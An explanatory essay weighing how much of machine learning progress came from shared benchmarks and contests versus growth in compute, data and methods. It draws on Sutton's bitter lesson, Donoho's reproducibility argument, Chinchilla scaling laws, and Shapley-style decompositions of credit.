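# How much of AI progress is due to benchmarks, and how much to computing power and data

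## What is being separated, and the terms needed

Machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence (AI) in which a program learns a task from examples instead of following rules that a person wrote. In the late 1990s its most prominent systems read handwritten digits, and by the 2020s they wrote software and answered graduate-level science questions. Between those periods, researchers organised much of their work around benchmarks, which are tasks with a shared dataset and a fixed scoring system, used to compare different methods. Over the same years, the amount of calculation that went into each system and the collections of examples both grew enormously.

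Because all of this happened at once, it is hard to tell what caused the progress, and well-informed people describe the period very differently. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, an essay from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, says that "competitive leaderboard climbing has been the main way machine learning advances". Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) says instead that "the story is dominated by scale". This view is close to the "bitter lesson", the claim that general methods which exploit growing computing power work best in the long run.

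The question is whether shared benchmarks caused a good part of the advance or mainly measured an advance that hardware and data made possible. A full answer needs a counterfactual, an account of what would have happened if there had been no benchmarks and everyone had been free to respond to their absence. Nobody can rerun those decades, so all the evidence is indirect.

### A benchmark, by example

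A simple case is MNIST, a set of handwritten digits from the 1990s. Each item is a picture, 28 pixels by 28, with a label giving the digit. The usual version has 60,000 pictures for training and 10,000 for testing. Researchers may use the training pictures however they like. The finished program then labels the test pictures, which it was not trained on, and its score is the share it gets right. Without that separation, a program could score perfectly by memorising the answers.

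*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2026) divides a benchmark into four parts: a learning problem, a dataset split into training and test portions, a metric, and a public leaderboard that ranks the entries. MNIST has all four, with identifying digits as the learning problem and accuracy as the metric. When a whole field uses public training data, a fixed metric and open competition on unseen test data, the arrangement is called the common task framework. DARPA, the US military's research agency, adopted it in the late 1980s after AI researchers had promised much more than they delivered, beginning with speech recognition contests.

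*Fairness and Machine Learning* (Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, 2021) reprints the MNIST leaderboard as it stood in February 1999. A plain linear classifier got 12% of the test digits wrong. A nearest-neighbour method, which copies the labels of the most similar training pictures, got 5% wrong, and the best entry, a combination of neural networks, got 0.7% wrong. Current methods get about 0.13% wrong, and researchers regard the task as solved.

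On that old leaderboard, a network named LeNet-5 has an error of 0.95%, and 0.8% after its makers added distorted copies of the training digits. The method is the same, so the gain came from data. But the leaderboard doesn't list how much computation each method used, so a reader cannot tell how much of the networks' lead over the linear classifier came from better design and how much from more computation. *Position* (2026), a paper on what machine learning research should value, argues more generally that benchmark-driven work can confound the effects of scale, data and compute.

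### Compute, data and methods

Compute is the amount of calculation that goes into training or running a model. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each roughly one addition or multiplication. A dataset is the set of examples a model learns from, and its size has no universal unit. For example, Our World in Data's *Data points used to train notable artificial intelligence systems* (2026) counts pictures for image models and words or tokens for language models. A token is a word or a piece of one.

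For today's language models, which learn by predicting the next token in a text, a short formula gives the training compute to a good approximation:

C = 6ND

Here C is the compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of tokens the model processes in training. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) explains the factor of 6. Running a token through the model takes about 2 FLOP per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. Working backwards through the model to work out how to change each parameter takes about twice as much, or 4 FLOP per parameter, which brings the total to 6. Training DeepMind's Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens therefore took about 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP.

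Dataset size in Our World in Data is easy to confuse with D in the formula. Our World in Data counts each example once, however often the model is trained on it, while D includes repeats. Training on the same dataset four times instead of once quadruples D and the compute used, but the dataset size stays the same.

What does all this calculation buy? Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 language models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on between 5 and 500 billion tokens each, and fitted a scaling law, a formula that predicts a model's error from its size and its training data:

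L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the loss, the model's average error in predicting the next token, so lower is better. E is a floor no model can get below, because text is never fully predictable. A/N^a is the penalty for having only N parameters. A sets how large the penalty is, and the exponent a sets how quickly it shrinks as the model grows. B/D^b is the corresponding penalty for training on only D tokens.

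In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues refitted the formula to data they recovered from one of the original charts, and got E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, a = 0.3478, B = 2085.43 and b = 0.3658. For a model with 1 billion parameters and 20 billion training tokens, each penalty is about 0.36, so the predicted loss is 2.53. This is the uncertainty of a choice among twelve or thirteen equally likely tokens. Training the model takes 6 × 10^9 × 2 × 10^10, or 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP.

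If the developers have ten times the compute and use the whole increase for a bigger model, the loss falls to about 2.33. Using it all for more tokens gives nearly the same result. If they instead make the model and the token count each about 3.2 times larger, the loss falls to 2.29. Splitting the increase this way, they would need only about six times the original compute, rather than ten, to reach 2.33.

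This saving is a small case of algorithmic progress, an improvement in methods that lets a model reach the same performance with less compute. In a real example, Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla with the same compute budget as an earlier DeepMind model, Gopher, but made it a quarter of the size and used more than four times the data. Chinchilla averaged 67.5% on MMLU, a benchmark of college-level multiple-choice questions, over 7% better than Gopher. Other improvements, such as a better network design, change the formula's constants, which are specific to one family of models and one kind of text.

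The formula is only a rough summary. Besiroglu and colleagues found that the original fitting procedure had stopped too early and that rounding one exponent had inflated the data penalty by about 13%. The practical rule from the original work, about 20 training tokens per parameter, has survived better. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, found that it held despite ambiguities of up to 15.2% in the original paper's parameter counts. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) reports that general-purpose regression methods fit the same data better than the formula does. The formula is still the plainest way to see how size, data and method trade off against one another, but it predicts loss and doesn't directly predict exam scores or usefulness.

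### How fast the inputs have grown

Most of the growth figures concern frontier models, the most capable models at a given date. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) estimates that training compute for the most compute-intensive models grows about 5-fold a year and training datasets about 2.5-fold. It also estimates that better algorithms have cut the compute needed for a given level of performance by a factor of 2 to 6 each year, a range wide enough to allow considerable disagreement about methods.

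Epoch AI's figures, updated in November 2026, agree on compute: 5 times a year for frontier language models since 2020, or about 10,000-fold in total, with Epoch AI giving a 90% interval of 4 to 6 times a year. On data the estimates differ more. Epoch AI has language datasets growing 3.7 times a year. Its records show how far the two inputs have travelled:

| Model | Date | Training compute (FLOP) | Training data (words or tokens) |
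|---|---|---|---|
| RNN LM (Johns Hopkins) | September 2010 | 5.4 × 10^16 | 6.4 million |
| Transformer (Google) | June 2017 | 7.4 × 10^18 | 1.9 billion |
| GPT-3 (OpenAI) | May 2020 | 3.1 × 10^23 | 370 billion |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 4.9 trillion |
| Llama 4 Behemoth (Meta) | April 2025 | 5.2 × 10^25 | 30 trillion |

From the top row to the bottom, compute grew about a billionfold and data about five-millionfold.

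Most of the yearly growth in compute comes from decisions to spend more money, and the rest comes from better hardware. Epoch AI estimates that a dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 1.5 times as much performance each year since 2023, while the cost of training has grown 3.5 times a year. The two estimates cover slightly different periods, but multiplied together they give growth in compute of about 5 times a year.

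### What a benchmark can do

Barocas and colleagues distinguish six roles that benchmark datasets play in research and practice. To divide credit for AI progress, we need to distinguish only four: measuring progress, selecting among methods, attracting and coordinating researchers, and supplying training data.

Measuring progress does not in itself add to it. Suppose a historian ran every image classifier built since 1990 on one test this year and wrote down the scores. The scores would be a record of the field, but recording them would not have improved any of the classifiers. People who say that benchmarks mostly recorded AI progress have something like this in mind.

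Selecting is different, because the scores change what researchers do next. Between 2006 and 2009 the film-rental company Netflix ran a contest with a $1 million prize for predicting how its subscribers would rate films. The contest made matrix factorisation well known. This technique describes each subscriber and each film by a short list of numbers and predicts a rating from how well the lists match. Researchers had proposed it for search in 1990 and for film recommendation in 1998, but until the Netflix leaderboard it was not clear that the technique beat the usual approach of looking up similar users or films. A benchmark can also select badly. Support vector machines, a rival technique, matched neural networks on the digit benchmarks of the 1990s, and Barocas and colleagues give this as one reason why interest in neural networks declined in that decade.

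A shared task attracts people to a problem and coordinates their work, since everyone can see which idea scored best and build on it. The Netflix contest is a clear example, with 44,014 submissions from 5,169 teams. How much the contest added to progress is much harder to measure, because some of those teams would otherwise have worked on something just as useful.

Last, a benchmark can also be training data. ImageNet is a large collection of photographs, labelled by about 49,000 online workers in 167 countries. The best-known image recognition contest used a subset of it with 1,000 categories. Engineers who wanted a network to recognise something else, such as animal species, often trained it on the contest data first and then adapted it. When that worked, both the benchmark and the data deserved credit, because they were the same pictures. This role matters less for language models, which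 learn mostly from web text that needs no hand labelling.

### Why benchmarks are not a fourth input

Bengio and colleagues name three drivers of progress at the frontier: compute, algorithmic advances and data. A benchmark is a way for people to organise their work and has no term of its own in the scaling law, so it can't be given a percentage as a fourth driver. It affects a model's loss only by changing the law's existing variables or constants. It may help researchers find a better method, which changes the constants, or it may supply examples, which raises D. It may also persuade someone to pay for a larger training run. The Max Planck essay notes that technology executives recite their MMLU scores to shareholders. This suggests that scores matter to the people who control budgets, but it doesn't show how much less they would have spent without them.

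Controlling for compute, data and method is therefore a misleading way to estimate the effect of benchmarks. An analyst who does this will find little effect, because benchmarks can affect progress only through those three factors.

Even the three recognised inputs are not fully separate. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI (2025)* presents evidence that some improved methods save more compute in larger training runs, so part of what looks like steady invention may result from steadily growing compute budgets. Measuring algorithmic progress also requires some kind of benchmark. For example, Bengio and colleagues call OpenAI's GPT-5 more efficient than its predecessor GPT-4.5 because it probably took less compute to train yet scores higher on a range of tests.

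If the owners of the small model described earlier, which has a loss of 2.53, paid for ten times the compute because of a good benchmark result, the loss would fall to 2.29. An analyst of inputs would credit the whole drop to compute, while a historian who asked why the owners spent the money would credit it to the benchmark. Both would be right, but adding their figures would count the same drop twice.

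## The arguments for benchmarks and for computing power

People who credit benchmarks for AI progress and people who credit computing power seldom answer each other directly. The best-known essay arguing for computing power does not discuss benchmarks, and the statistician who has made the fullest case for benchmarks concedes that enormous computations worked.

### General methods and cheaper computation

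In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), Rich Sutton reviews 70 years of AI research and concludes that general methods that exploit computation are ultimately the most effective, by a large margin. Sutton is a pioneer of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards.

He starts from the price of computation, which has fallen exponentially for decades. Researchers see little of this fall during a single project, so they work as though they will always have the same computing power. On that assumption, the obvious way to improve a program is to build in what people know about the task. This helps in the short term, and researchers find it satisfying. But it makes the program more complicated and less able to use extra computation, and it takes time away from methods that could use it. Some years later, computation is far cheaper, and a program that relies on search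 or learning overtakes the one built on human knowledge. AI chips have recently improved by about 1.5 times a year. At that rate, a dollar buys 3.4 times as much computation after three years and 58 times as much after ten.

Sutton supports this with four cases. In chess, the program that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 searched through vast numbers of possible moves and replies, while most computer chess researchers had been trying to encode human understanding of the game. The same happened in Go about 20 years later, with a program that combined search with learning from games it played against itself. In speech recognition, programs that used knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract lost a DARPA competition in the 1970s to statistical methods that did much more computation. In computer vision, researchers first wrote programs to find edges or simple shapes,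 and later replaced these with neural networks that learn what to look for.

Vision is a less clear example than chess. As Sutton says, modern networks still use convolution, which applies the same small filter at every position in a picture. This builds in something people know about pictures, that a dog is still a dog wherever it appears in the frame. So the networks that succeeded in vision still had a little built-in knowledge, but much less than the methods they beat, and they used more computation.

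The bitter lesson applies less well to some problems in physics. In notes on the essay, Michael Nielsen quotes the physicist Kyle Cranmer on lattice field theory, which models particles and forces on a grid of points. Cranmer reports that some of its problems are nearly hopeless for ordinary deep learning but become workable once researchers build in the symmetries of the physics. Learning without those symmetries seems to take much more data and compute, and Cranmer suggests, with a question mark, that it takes "exponentially" more. If that is right, cheaper chips will not make up the difference soon. Danilo Rezende of DeepMind agrees and adds protein folding and computer graphics as examples. Rezende thinks the bitter lesson applies more where domain knowledge is weak.

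These examples would count heavily against Sutton if the methods with built-in knowledge kept their lead while compute grew, say, a hundredfold. Without a deadline, his defenders could always reply that the general method needs more time. Sutton gives a rough one when he says that massively more computation becomes available in a "slightly longer" time than a typical research project.

Sutton's starting point also explains less about recent years than about the decades before. By Epoch AI's estimates, cheaper hardware accounts for only about a quarter of the recent growth in training compute, measured on a logarithmic scale. Sutton explains what researchers should do with computation once they have it, but not why companies decided to buy so much of it.

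### The missing step about benchmarks

Sutton compares general methods with built-in human knowledge. A benchmark is neither, since a leaderboard can rank a program full of hand-written rules alongside a huge neural network. To use the essay against benchmarks, one must also assume that researchers would have found the general methods and switched to them about as soon without shared tests, because growing compute would have made the advantage obvious anyway.

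The essay gives little support to that premise. Sutton describes researchers who learn slowly and reluctantly. The chess researchers dismissed the 1997 result as brute force, and he thinks that AI researchers as a whole still had not learned the lesson in 2019. Something has to change the minds of people who resist that strongly, and in three of his four cases there was a public contest that could do that. The chess and Go matches had no shared dataset, so they were not benchmarks in the strict sense, but they produced results that nobody could dispute. The speech competition was closer to a benchmark.

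Still, cheap computation might do the same job more slowly. Once a method is much better and anyone can run it on an ordinary machine, researchers will adopt it with or without a leaderboard. Comparing when a general method became affordable with when researchers in a field switched to it would test the added premise. The premise looks plausible if they switched as soon as they could afford to, with no common test to push them, and doubtful if they could have afforded it for years but switched only after a contest.

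### Shared data, shared code and contests

David Donoho, a statistician at Stanford, argues in *Data Science at the Singularity* (2023) that the speed of recent AI progress came from how researchers organised their work. He points to three practices that matured together in the 2010s. Researchers shared their data, shared code that others could rerun exactly, and competed on "challenge problems", which follow the common task framework. He calls the combination "frictionless reproducibility" because it lets researchers reproduce each other's results with almost no human effort.

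Researchers can now build on each other's results quickly. A researcher who hears of a new result can download the code and data and have the experiment running within minutes. She changes one component, checks whether the score rises, and if it does, posts her version for others to build on. Papers used to come with only some of their code and data, and anyone trying to reproduce them kept running into undocumented steps. Experienced researchers learned to distrust other people's results and so built on them less. Donoho believes the progress of the last decade would have taken more than a decade without the new practices, because far fewer people would have been able to contribute and doubts about individual results would have discouraged those who did.

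This claim is about speed and credits three practices jointly. Donoho thinks that fields lacking any one of them move more slowly, and he warns against concluding that "it's all challenges". To judge benchmarks, we need to know what challenges add when people already share data and code. Donoho says he came to believe "against my inclinations" that challenges were essential. His reason is that a challenge defines the task, draws people to it and reduces each contribution to a single number that others can check and try to beat.

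Yet two of his most vivid examples involve no contest. One is Seurat, a software package for analysing the activity of genes in single cells. Within a few meetings, a biologist he was working with went from wondering whether to trust it to insisting that nobody would take the results seriously without it. Competing packages existed, and Donoho concluded that Seurat spread because it was the easiest to adopt. In the other example, the development of the Covid-19 vaccines, he credits the rapid publication of the virus's genetic sequence and the sharing of code to analyse it. Both examples support the idea that sharing speeds up research, but they provide little evidence about leaderboards. The Seurat example also suggests that, without a test of quality, convenience can determine which tools spread.

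Protein folding also fits Donoho's argument poorly. Since 1994 researchers have competed roughly every two years in CASP, a contest to predict the three-dimensional structure of proteins from their sequences. By Donoho's account, the contest followed all three practices rigorously and brought gradual improvement for three decades. Then DeepMind entered, "deployed overwhelming computational resources", and won. Elsewhere he credits the jump to new ideas and energy from machine learning. Either way, the three practices were in place long before progress became fast, so they were not enough to speed it up. They may still have been necessary, since DeepMind had a well-defined problem and decades of shared work to start from. If Rezende is right that built-in knowledge was important in protein folding, the case fits Sutton's argument poorly as well.

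Donoho also acknowledges that many of the papers this loop produces take an existing system and either add a step before or after it or adjust settings that nobody had explored. Software can already do part of this automatically, and he expects such automation to bring only "incremental bumps to performance". On this account, contests help researchers quickly exploit existing good ideas, but it is less clear how much they contribute to the larger ideas.

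### If deep learning had never taken off

Donoho thinks that researchers would still have made striking progress, mainly with other methods, if deep learning had not taken off in 2012 and the transformer had not followed in 2017. Deep learning is the use of neural networks with many layers, and the transformer is the network design behind today's language models.

He gives two reasons. First, contests in earlier decades had already raised the recognition of faces, fingerprints, irises, voices and text from poor to human-level performance, using methods older than deep learning. Second, in 2020 John Zarka and colleagues published an image classifier with a clearer mathematical basis that, he says, could have matched AlexNet, the neural network that won the ImageNet contest in 2012. If someone had entered it in 2012, its descendants might have received the attention and money instead.

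The second reason depends a good deal on hindsight. The alternative appeared eight years after AlexNet, and matching AlexNet's score does not show that a method would have kept improving with a thousand or a million times more computation. Sutton argues that this ability to keep improving is decisive, and methods can differ greatly in it. Researchers could test the alternatives by training modern versions of them with the data and compute that neural networks later received. If they fell steadily further behind, that would be evidence against Donoho's counterfactual.

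The counterfactual removes deep learning but keeps everything else, including the investment. Donoho says in a footnote that other methods would have improved similarly if society had put equivalent resources behind them, including thousands of highly paid researchers and billions of dollars of computing. So even if the counterfactual is right, it compares one method with another and doesn't test the importance of benchmarks. That test would require removing the contests and keeping the money, which is harder to imagine, partly because the contests influenced where the money went.

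### Scaling, luck and the cost forecast

Donoho opposes "brutal scaling", his term for throwing more and better computing resources at a problem. He concedes that it worked over the previous ten years, but describes it as a speculative bet that "paid off by amazing luck". That success may have been impossible to predict, but this doesn't reduce how much scaling contributed, so he concedes more than his wording suggests.

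Donoho's main objection is that large increases in computation yield small gains in performance, and he cites charts from Hoffmann and colleagues' work on the Chinchilla model. The scaling law that Besiroglu and colleagues refitted to the same data allows a rough calculation. If developers divide extra compute evenly between model size and data, the part of the loss above the unavoidable minimum shrinks in proportion to compute raised to the power −0.18. Ten times the compute removes about a third of it, and halving it takes about 49 times the compute. Donoho is right that this is a lot of compute for the improvement. Whether it is too much depends on what a lower loss is worth to the people paying for the compute, which the formula doesn't measure.

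He then forecast that training costs could not grow by another factor of 100 or 1,000, as they had in the previous decade. He argued that Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, had already ended, that data centres were using a noticeable fraction of the world's energy, and that ageing societies would want to spend their savings on medicine and nursing.

He published this in October 2023. Epoch AI's growth rates, 3.5 times a year for the cost of training and 5 times a year for compute, give a rough test:

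| Growth since October 2023, if the trends hold | Cost of training | Compute |
|---|---|---|
| By December 2026 | about 50-fold | about 160-fold |
| Date of a 100-fold increase | mid-2027 | August 2026 |
| Date of a 1,000-fold increase | spring 2029 | early 2028 |

On these trends, the cost of the largest training runs will grow more than a hundredfold within the first four years of the decade that Donoho had in mind, so his forecast that it would not looks likely to fail. His forecast that it would not grow a thousandfold could still hold. He put the computing budgets of 2023 at hundreds of millions of dollars a year, and a thousand times that is hundreds of billions, which even the richest companies would struggle to spend on training alone.

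The table extends average rates, and individual models vary widely around them. Llama 4 Behemoth, for example, used only about 2.5 times as much compute as GPT-4, two years later. But Epoch AI's figure for total growth since 2020, about 10,000-fold, supports the same conclusion as the table. GPT-4 used about 68 times as much compute as GPT-3, so if that total is measured from GPT-3, compute grew roughly 150-fold after GPT-4.

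Donoho also expected further scaling to bring smaller gains than before. Models have kept improving quickly, but developers changed their methods as they scaled up, so the improvement alone does not show how much compute contributed.

Donoho is more convincing when he argues that computing power was never an independent force. He answers Sutton with the example of the fast Fourier transform, a 1960s method for breaking a signal into its component frequencies. It cuts the work from about n² steps to about n log n, which for a million data points means roughly 50,000 times fewer steps. Ideas like this made mobile phones and digital media possible, and sales of these products paid for better chips. Donoho says that without the ideas, investors would have stopped funding Moore's law.

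This argument only partly answers Sutton. The fast Fourier transform is a general method that gets more out of computation, which is what Sutton recommends; he objects to building in people's beliefs about chess or speech. But the economic point still holds, and it applies to benchmarks too. If demand for useful products paid for the hardware, whatever improved those products or persuaded investors of their promise deserves some of the credit that usually goes to compute.

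### Success without a theory

In his Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems essay, Moritz Hardt credits benchmarks more than Donoho does and is more puzzled about why they worked. He writes, "They shouldn't have worked and, yet, they did."

A test set gives an unbiased score only if nobody uses it to choose among models, so statisticians advised researchers to keep it hidden. Machine learning researchers instead put their test sets on the internet and consulted them constantly. If a thousand teams submit classifiers to a test of 10,000 pictures, and every classifier is really 90% accurate, chance alone will typically move each score by about 0.3 percentage points, and the best score will be about one point too high. A field that kept adopting such winners could report higher scores for years without building better models. But Hardt cites evidence that the progress was real, since rankings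 of models largely hold up on new datasets even though their exact scores do not.

That evidence suggests that benchmarks selected good methods. Hardt's broader argument is weaker. He writes that anyone who accepts that AI progress is real must also accept that benchmarks have "in some sense" worked, but this does not separate the contribution of benchmarks from that of growing compute. His own account of the transformer closely fits Sutton's lesson, since he says it was much easier to scale up than the recurrent networks it replaced and quickly took over. He also says that researchers got away with neglecting the theory of benchmarks "mostly by sheer luck". Donoho says much the same of scaling, so luck is not a reason to favor either explanation.

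Rapid progress in a period when benchmarks select badly would count against Hardt's argument, and he describes how such a period could come about. Language models train on huge crawls of the web, so a weaker model may score higher because it saw more material resembling the test. Rankings that combine many tasks can change when someone adds an irrelevant weak model to the list. As models overtake the people who grade them, researchers are running out of ways to test them. If these problems are as serious as he thinks and language models keep improving anyway, something other than good benchmarks is causing much of the progress. A defender could answer that companies now rely on private tests, but that would be a different system from open competition on public data.

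The computer scientist Ben Recht agrees with Hardt about the past. In *Metascience of Pull Requests* (2025), he calls frictionless reproducibility "the primary driver of machine learning progress". (A pull request is a proposed change to shared code.) He thinks researchers would never have built anything if they had followed the advice of classical statistics, with its significance tests and error bars. Instead, they could try each other's code and decide whether it worked. Recht also says that nobody has properly explained why this practice succeeds, and complains that people would rather devise more statistical tests than find out. His ranking of the causes is therefore a judgement from experience. He and Hardt have written a textbook together, so their views are not independent.

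Recht does not extend the argument to today's AI products. In a separate post, he writes that people rate coding agents based on coders' experiences and managers' hopes, and that no leaderboard will settle the value of generative AI. If so, some of the selection that once happened through benchmarks now happens in the market.

Andrew Gordon Wilson, a machine learning researcher at New York University, argues that without benchmarks, deep learning might have come many years later. This claim is easier to assess than the statement that benchmarks "worked", because it concerns a delay. It also fits with Sutton's view, since falling computing prices would limit how long the delay could last. Evidence that researchers were already moving to neural networks before any contest result would count against Wilson's claim. It fits less well with Donoho's counterfactual, because if another method could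 have filled the same role, a long delay to deep learning would have mattered much less.

### Replies to the case for sharing and contests

The *Harvard Data Science Review* published Donoho's article with 16 replies, which the statistician Andrew Gelman lists in his blog post *19 ways of looking at data science at the singularity*. Judging by the titles, much of the exchange concerned causes and counterfactuals. The replies include Recht's *The Mechanics of Frictionless Reproducibility*, Peter Rousseeuw's *An Alternate History for Machine Learning?*, and *A Familiar, Invisible Engine Is Driving the AI Revolution* by Matan Gavish, who has worked with Donoho on reproducible computing.

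The most useful objection comes from Gelman's (2024) reply, *Hopes and Limitations of Reproducible Statistics and Machine Learning*. He notes that people usually credit modern machine learning to new algorithms, big data and fast parallel computing. He accepts that sharing and focused goals helped researchers make progress in algorithms, but adds that they also helped to spread ideas "that would have been developed anyway". For those ideas, the practices brought success sooner but didn't change the content. Gelman doesn't say which ideas he means or estimate the quantity in dispute, which is how much later they would have arrived.

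He also doubts that machine learning is as frictionless as Donoho says. Colleagues in computer science complain to him that much of the work at top conferences still cannot be reproduced, because researchers under pressure to report regular breakthroughs tune their methods to the problem and leave out details. This is hearsay, but if the field advanced quickly while many of its papers were irreproducible, frictionless reproducibility can explain only part of the speed.

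Jessica Hullman, whose comments Gelman includes in *19 ways of looking at data science at the singularity*, calls frictionless reproducibility a critical driver of success but says it is hard to tell how much of that success is overfit to the standard benchmarks. She describes a chart from a talk she had just seen on certified robustness, a guarantee that small changes to an input cannot change a model's answer. The chart showed that certified robustness on standard datasets such as ImageNet and MNIST had hardly improved in seven or eight years. One chart is thin evidence, but in this case researchers had shared tests and growing compute and still made little progress. This suggests that neither is enough when nobody has a good idea for the problem.

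If open sharing drives progress, secrecy should slow the leading companies down. Donoho complained in 2023 that most of the large laboratories no longer shared their data or models, and he expected their advantage from scale to be temporary. Yet OpenAI has released neither the training data nor the training code for GPT-4.5 or its more efficient successor, GPT-5, so at least some improvement in methods continues in secret. This weakens the case for sharing more than the case for benchmarks, because closed laboratories still compete on public tests. They also draw on years of open research, and any slowdown from secrecy may take longer to appear.

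### Where the two sides are compatible

Much of the disagreement between Sutton and Donoho comes from the different periods they consider. Sutton writes about which methods win out over 70 years, while Donoho writes about the speed of progress in a single decade. If contests brought deep learning forward by five years, that would be a small correction over Sutton's 70 years, but it could account for half of the progress from 2012 to 2022. Both could therefore be right, with falling computing prices determining which methods eventually win and benchmarks affecting how soon researchers notice them.

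Donoho and Sutton disagree about what can replace scale. Donoho expects a worldwide community tinkering with shared code to outdo brute force in the long run, while Sutton thinks that small gains from human cleverness fade as computation grows. Evidence could help settle this by showing how much improved methods add at a fixed amount of compute and whether their advantage lasts as compute grows.

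Compute and benchmarks also reinforced each other, which makes it hard to credit one over the other. Donoho estimates that the world's computing capacity grew perhaps 10,000-fold after the smartphone era began, and the cloud services that made it easy to share data and code were part of that growth. Without cheap computation, the practices he admires would have been much slower. Benchmarks, in turn, give companies that want to win contests a reason to buy more chips, because, as Donoho observes, researchers get almost no credit for matching a result at a fraction of the cost.

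## Why shares of credit depend on the comparison chosen

Suppose a field moves from an old method run on little compute to a new method run on much more, and its benchmark score rises from 50 to 90. To divide those 40 points between method and compute, we need two more scores, for the combinations that the field skipped. In this invented example they are 60 and 55:

| | Little compute | Much compute |
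|---|---|---|
| Old method | 50 | 60 |
| New method | 55 | 90 |

An analyst who adds compute first credits compute with 10 points (from 50 to 60) and the method with the other 30. An analyst who adds the method first credits the method with 5 points (from 50 to 55) and compute with the other 35. Neither has made a mistake, and both accounts add up to 40 points, but compute gets a quarter of the credit in the first and seven-eighths in the second.

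The accounts differ because much of the gain requires both the method and the compute. Compute alone adds 10 points and the method alone adds 5, so the remaining 25 appear only when the field has both. Better measurement can't show which of the two those 25 points belong to. *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (Lewontin, 2006), an essay on genes and environment first published in 1974, gives the example of two men building a wall. If both lay bricks, we can count each man's bricks. But if one mixes mortar and the other lays bricks, comparing the volume of mortar with the volume of bricks would make no sense.

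Removing one cause at a time doesn't solve the problem. Taking the extra compute away from the finished system lowers its score by 35 points, and taking the new method away lowers it by 30. Those losses add up to 65 points, but the whole gain was 40. So one researcher can correctly show that most of the gain disappears without the compute, and another that most of it disappears without the method.

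### Averaging over the orders

A Shapley decomposition averages what each cause adds over every order in which the causes could be added. Here there are only two orders. Compute adds 10 points if it comes first and 35 if it comes second, so it gets 22.5. The method adds 5 points if it comes first and 30 if it comes second, so it gets 17.5. Each cause therefore gets what it adds alone, plus half of the 25 points that need both. The same calculation works with more causes, although three have six possible orders and ten have more than 3.6 million. Some published estimates of progress in language models use Shapley decompositions.

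The shares always add up to the total, and nobody has to justify a particular order. However, the equal split of the joint gain is a convention. No change anyone could make to this field would move its score by 22.5 points. Someone who wants to know how much lower the score would have been if compute had been frozen needs the 35-point figure.

Shapley shares also depend on how finely the analyst divides the causes. Suppose the analyst splits compute into better chips and bigger budgets, and assumes that the field needs both to get from little compute to much. Chips, budgets and the method then get 13.3 points each, so compute's combined share rises from 22.5 to 26.7 points even though the scores haven't changed.

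A different approach is to measure how much of the variation in scores across many systems is associated with each cause. Lewontin's main objection is that the answer depends on which cases are in the sample. If every system in the sample uses the new method, the scores range from 55 to 90 and compute explains all of the variation. If every system has a lot of compute, the scores range from 60 to 90 and the method explains all of it.

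*Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson, 2022) cites earlier work which found that compute explains 71% of the variance in performance on ImageNet. Every system in that comparison was scored on ImageNet, so the existence of the benchmark did not vary and could not explain any of the variance, however much it mattered to progress.

### Adding the benchmark to the example

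Suppose the benchmark not only supplied the scores but also influenced which method researchers chose. They adopted the new method with the benchmark, and would have had an even chance of adopting it without. With much compute, the new method scores 90 and the old one 60, so the expected score without the benchmark would have been 75. The benchmark's contribution is the difference between 90 and 75, or 15 points.

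Those 15 points are already part of the 40, so listing 22.5 points for compute, 17.5 for the method and 15 for the benchmark would count the 15 twice and give a total of 55.

The figure of 15 depends heavily on the assumed even chance. With much compute the new method is worth 30 points, so the benchmark's contribution is

30 × (1 − p)

where p is the probability that researchers would have adopted the method anyway. If p is 0.9, the benchmark contributed 3 points, and if p is 0.1, it contributed 27. The four scores in the table tell us nothing about p, and neither would a perfect scaling law.

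The benchmark's contribution also depends on compute. With little compute, the new method adds only 5 points, so with an even chance of adoption the benchmark contributes 2.5 points. In this example, the growth of compute makes the benchmark's contribution six times as large.

### What "without benchmarks" could mean

A sensible value for p depends on what we imagine in place of the benchmark. People who argue about p may be imagining quite different situations.

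To estimate the effect of never having had a benchmark, we would need to know how researchers would have chosen among methods without one. They might have relied on demonstrations, sales, private tests or the opinions of senior colleagues, and we would need to know how often these would have led them to the better method. We would also have to decide whether the shared data disappears along with the scoring.

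One serious attempt to estimate a benchmark's share of the credit concerns search engines. TREC is an annual contest, started in 1992 by the US standards agency NIST, in which research groups test their search systems on shared collections of documents and queries. *Economic Impact Assessment of NIST's Text REtrieval Conference (TREC) Program* (Rowe, Wood and colleagues, 2010) compared what happened with a scenario in which nobody had created TREC. The researchers it surveyed estimated, on average, that people could find what they wanted on the web in about half the time in 2009 as in 1999, and that TREC's activities had enabled 32% of the improvement.

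This is an informed opinion, but a weak basis for a causal estimate. Of the 93 respondents in the United States, 91 had used TREC's test collections, so the sample consisted mostly of people who had found them useful. Google's chief economist, Hal Varian, praised TREC but told the researchers that its influence on web search had been weaker since the early 2000s, when its collections fell behind those of the search companies in size. That period includes most of the decade in question. The 32% also covers the whole programme of data, evaluation methods and workshops, not just the contest.

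Rowe and colleagues then calculated that without TREC, Americans would have spent up to 3.15 billion more hours on web searches over the decade. Even this upper limit may be too high, because it assumes that nobody would have found the TREC-related improvements another way before 2009.

If the benchmark had arrived some years later, researchers could have reached the same method by other routes in the meantime. Suppose that without the benchmark, they had a one-in-five chance of adopting the method each year. After three years there would be a 51% chance that they still had not adopted it, so the benchmark's contribution would be about 15 points, as before. It would be 24 points after one year and only about 3 after ten. The same benchmark can therefore account for more than half of the 40 points or hardly any, depending on when the analyst makes the comparison.

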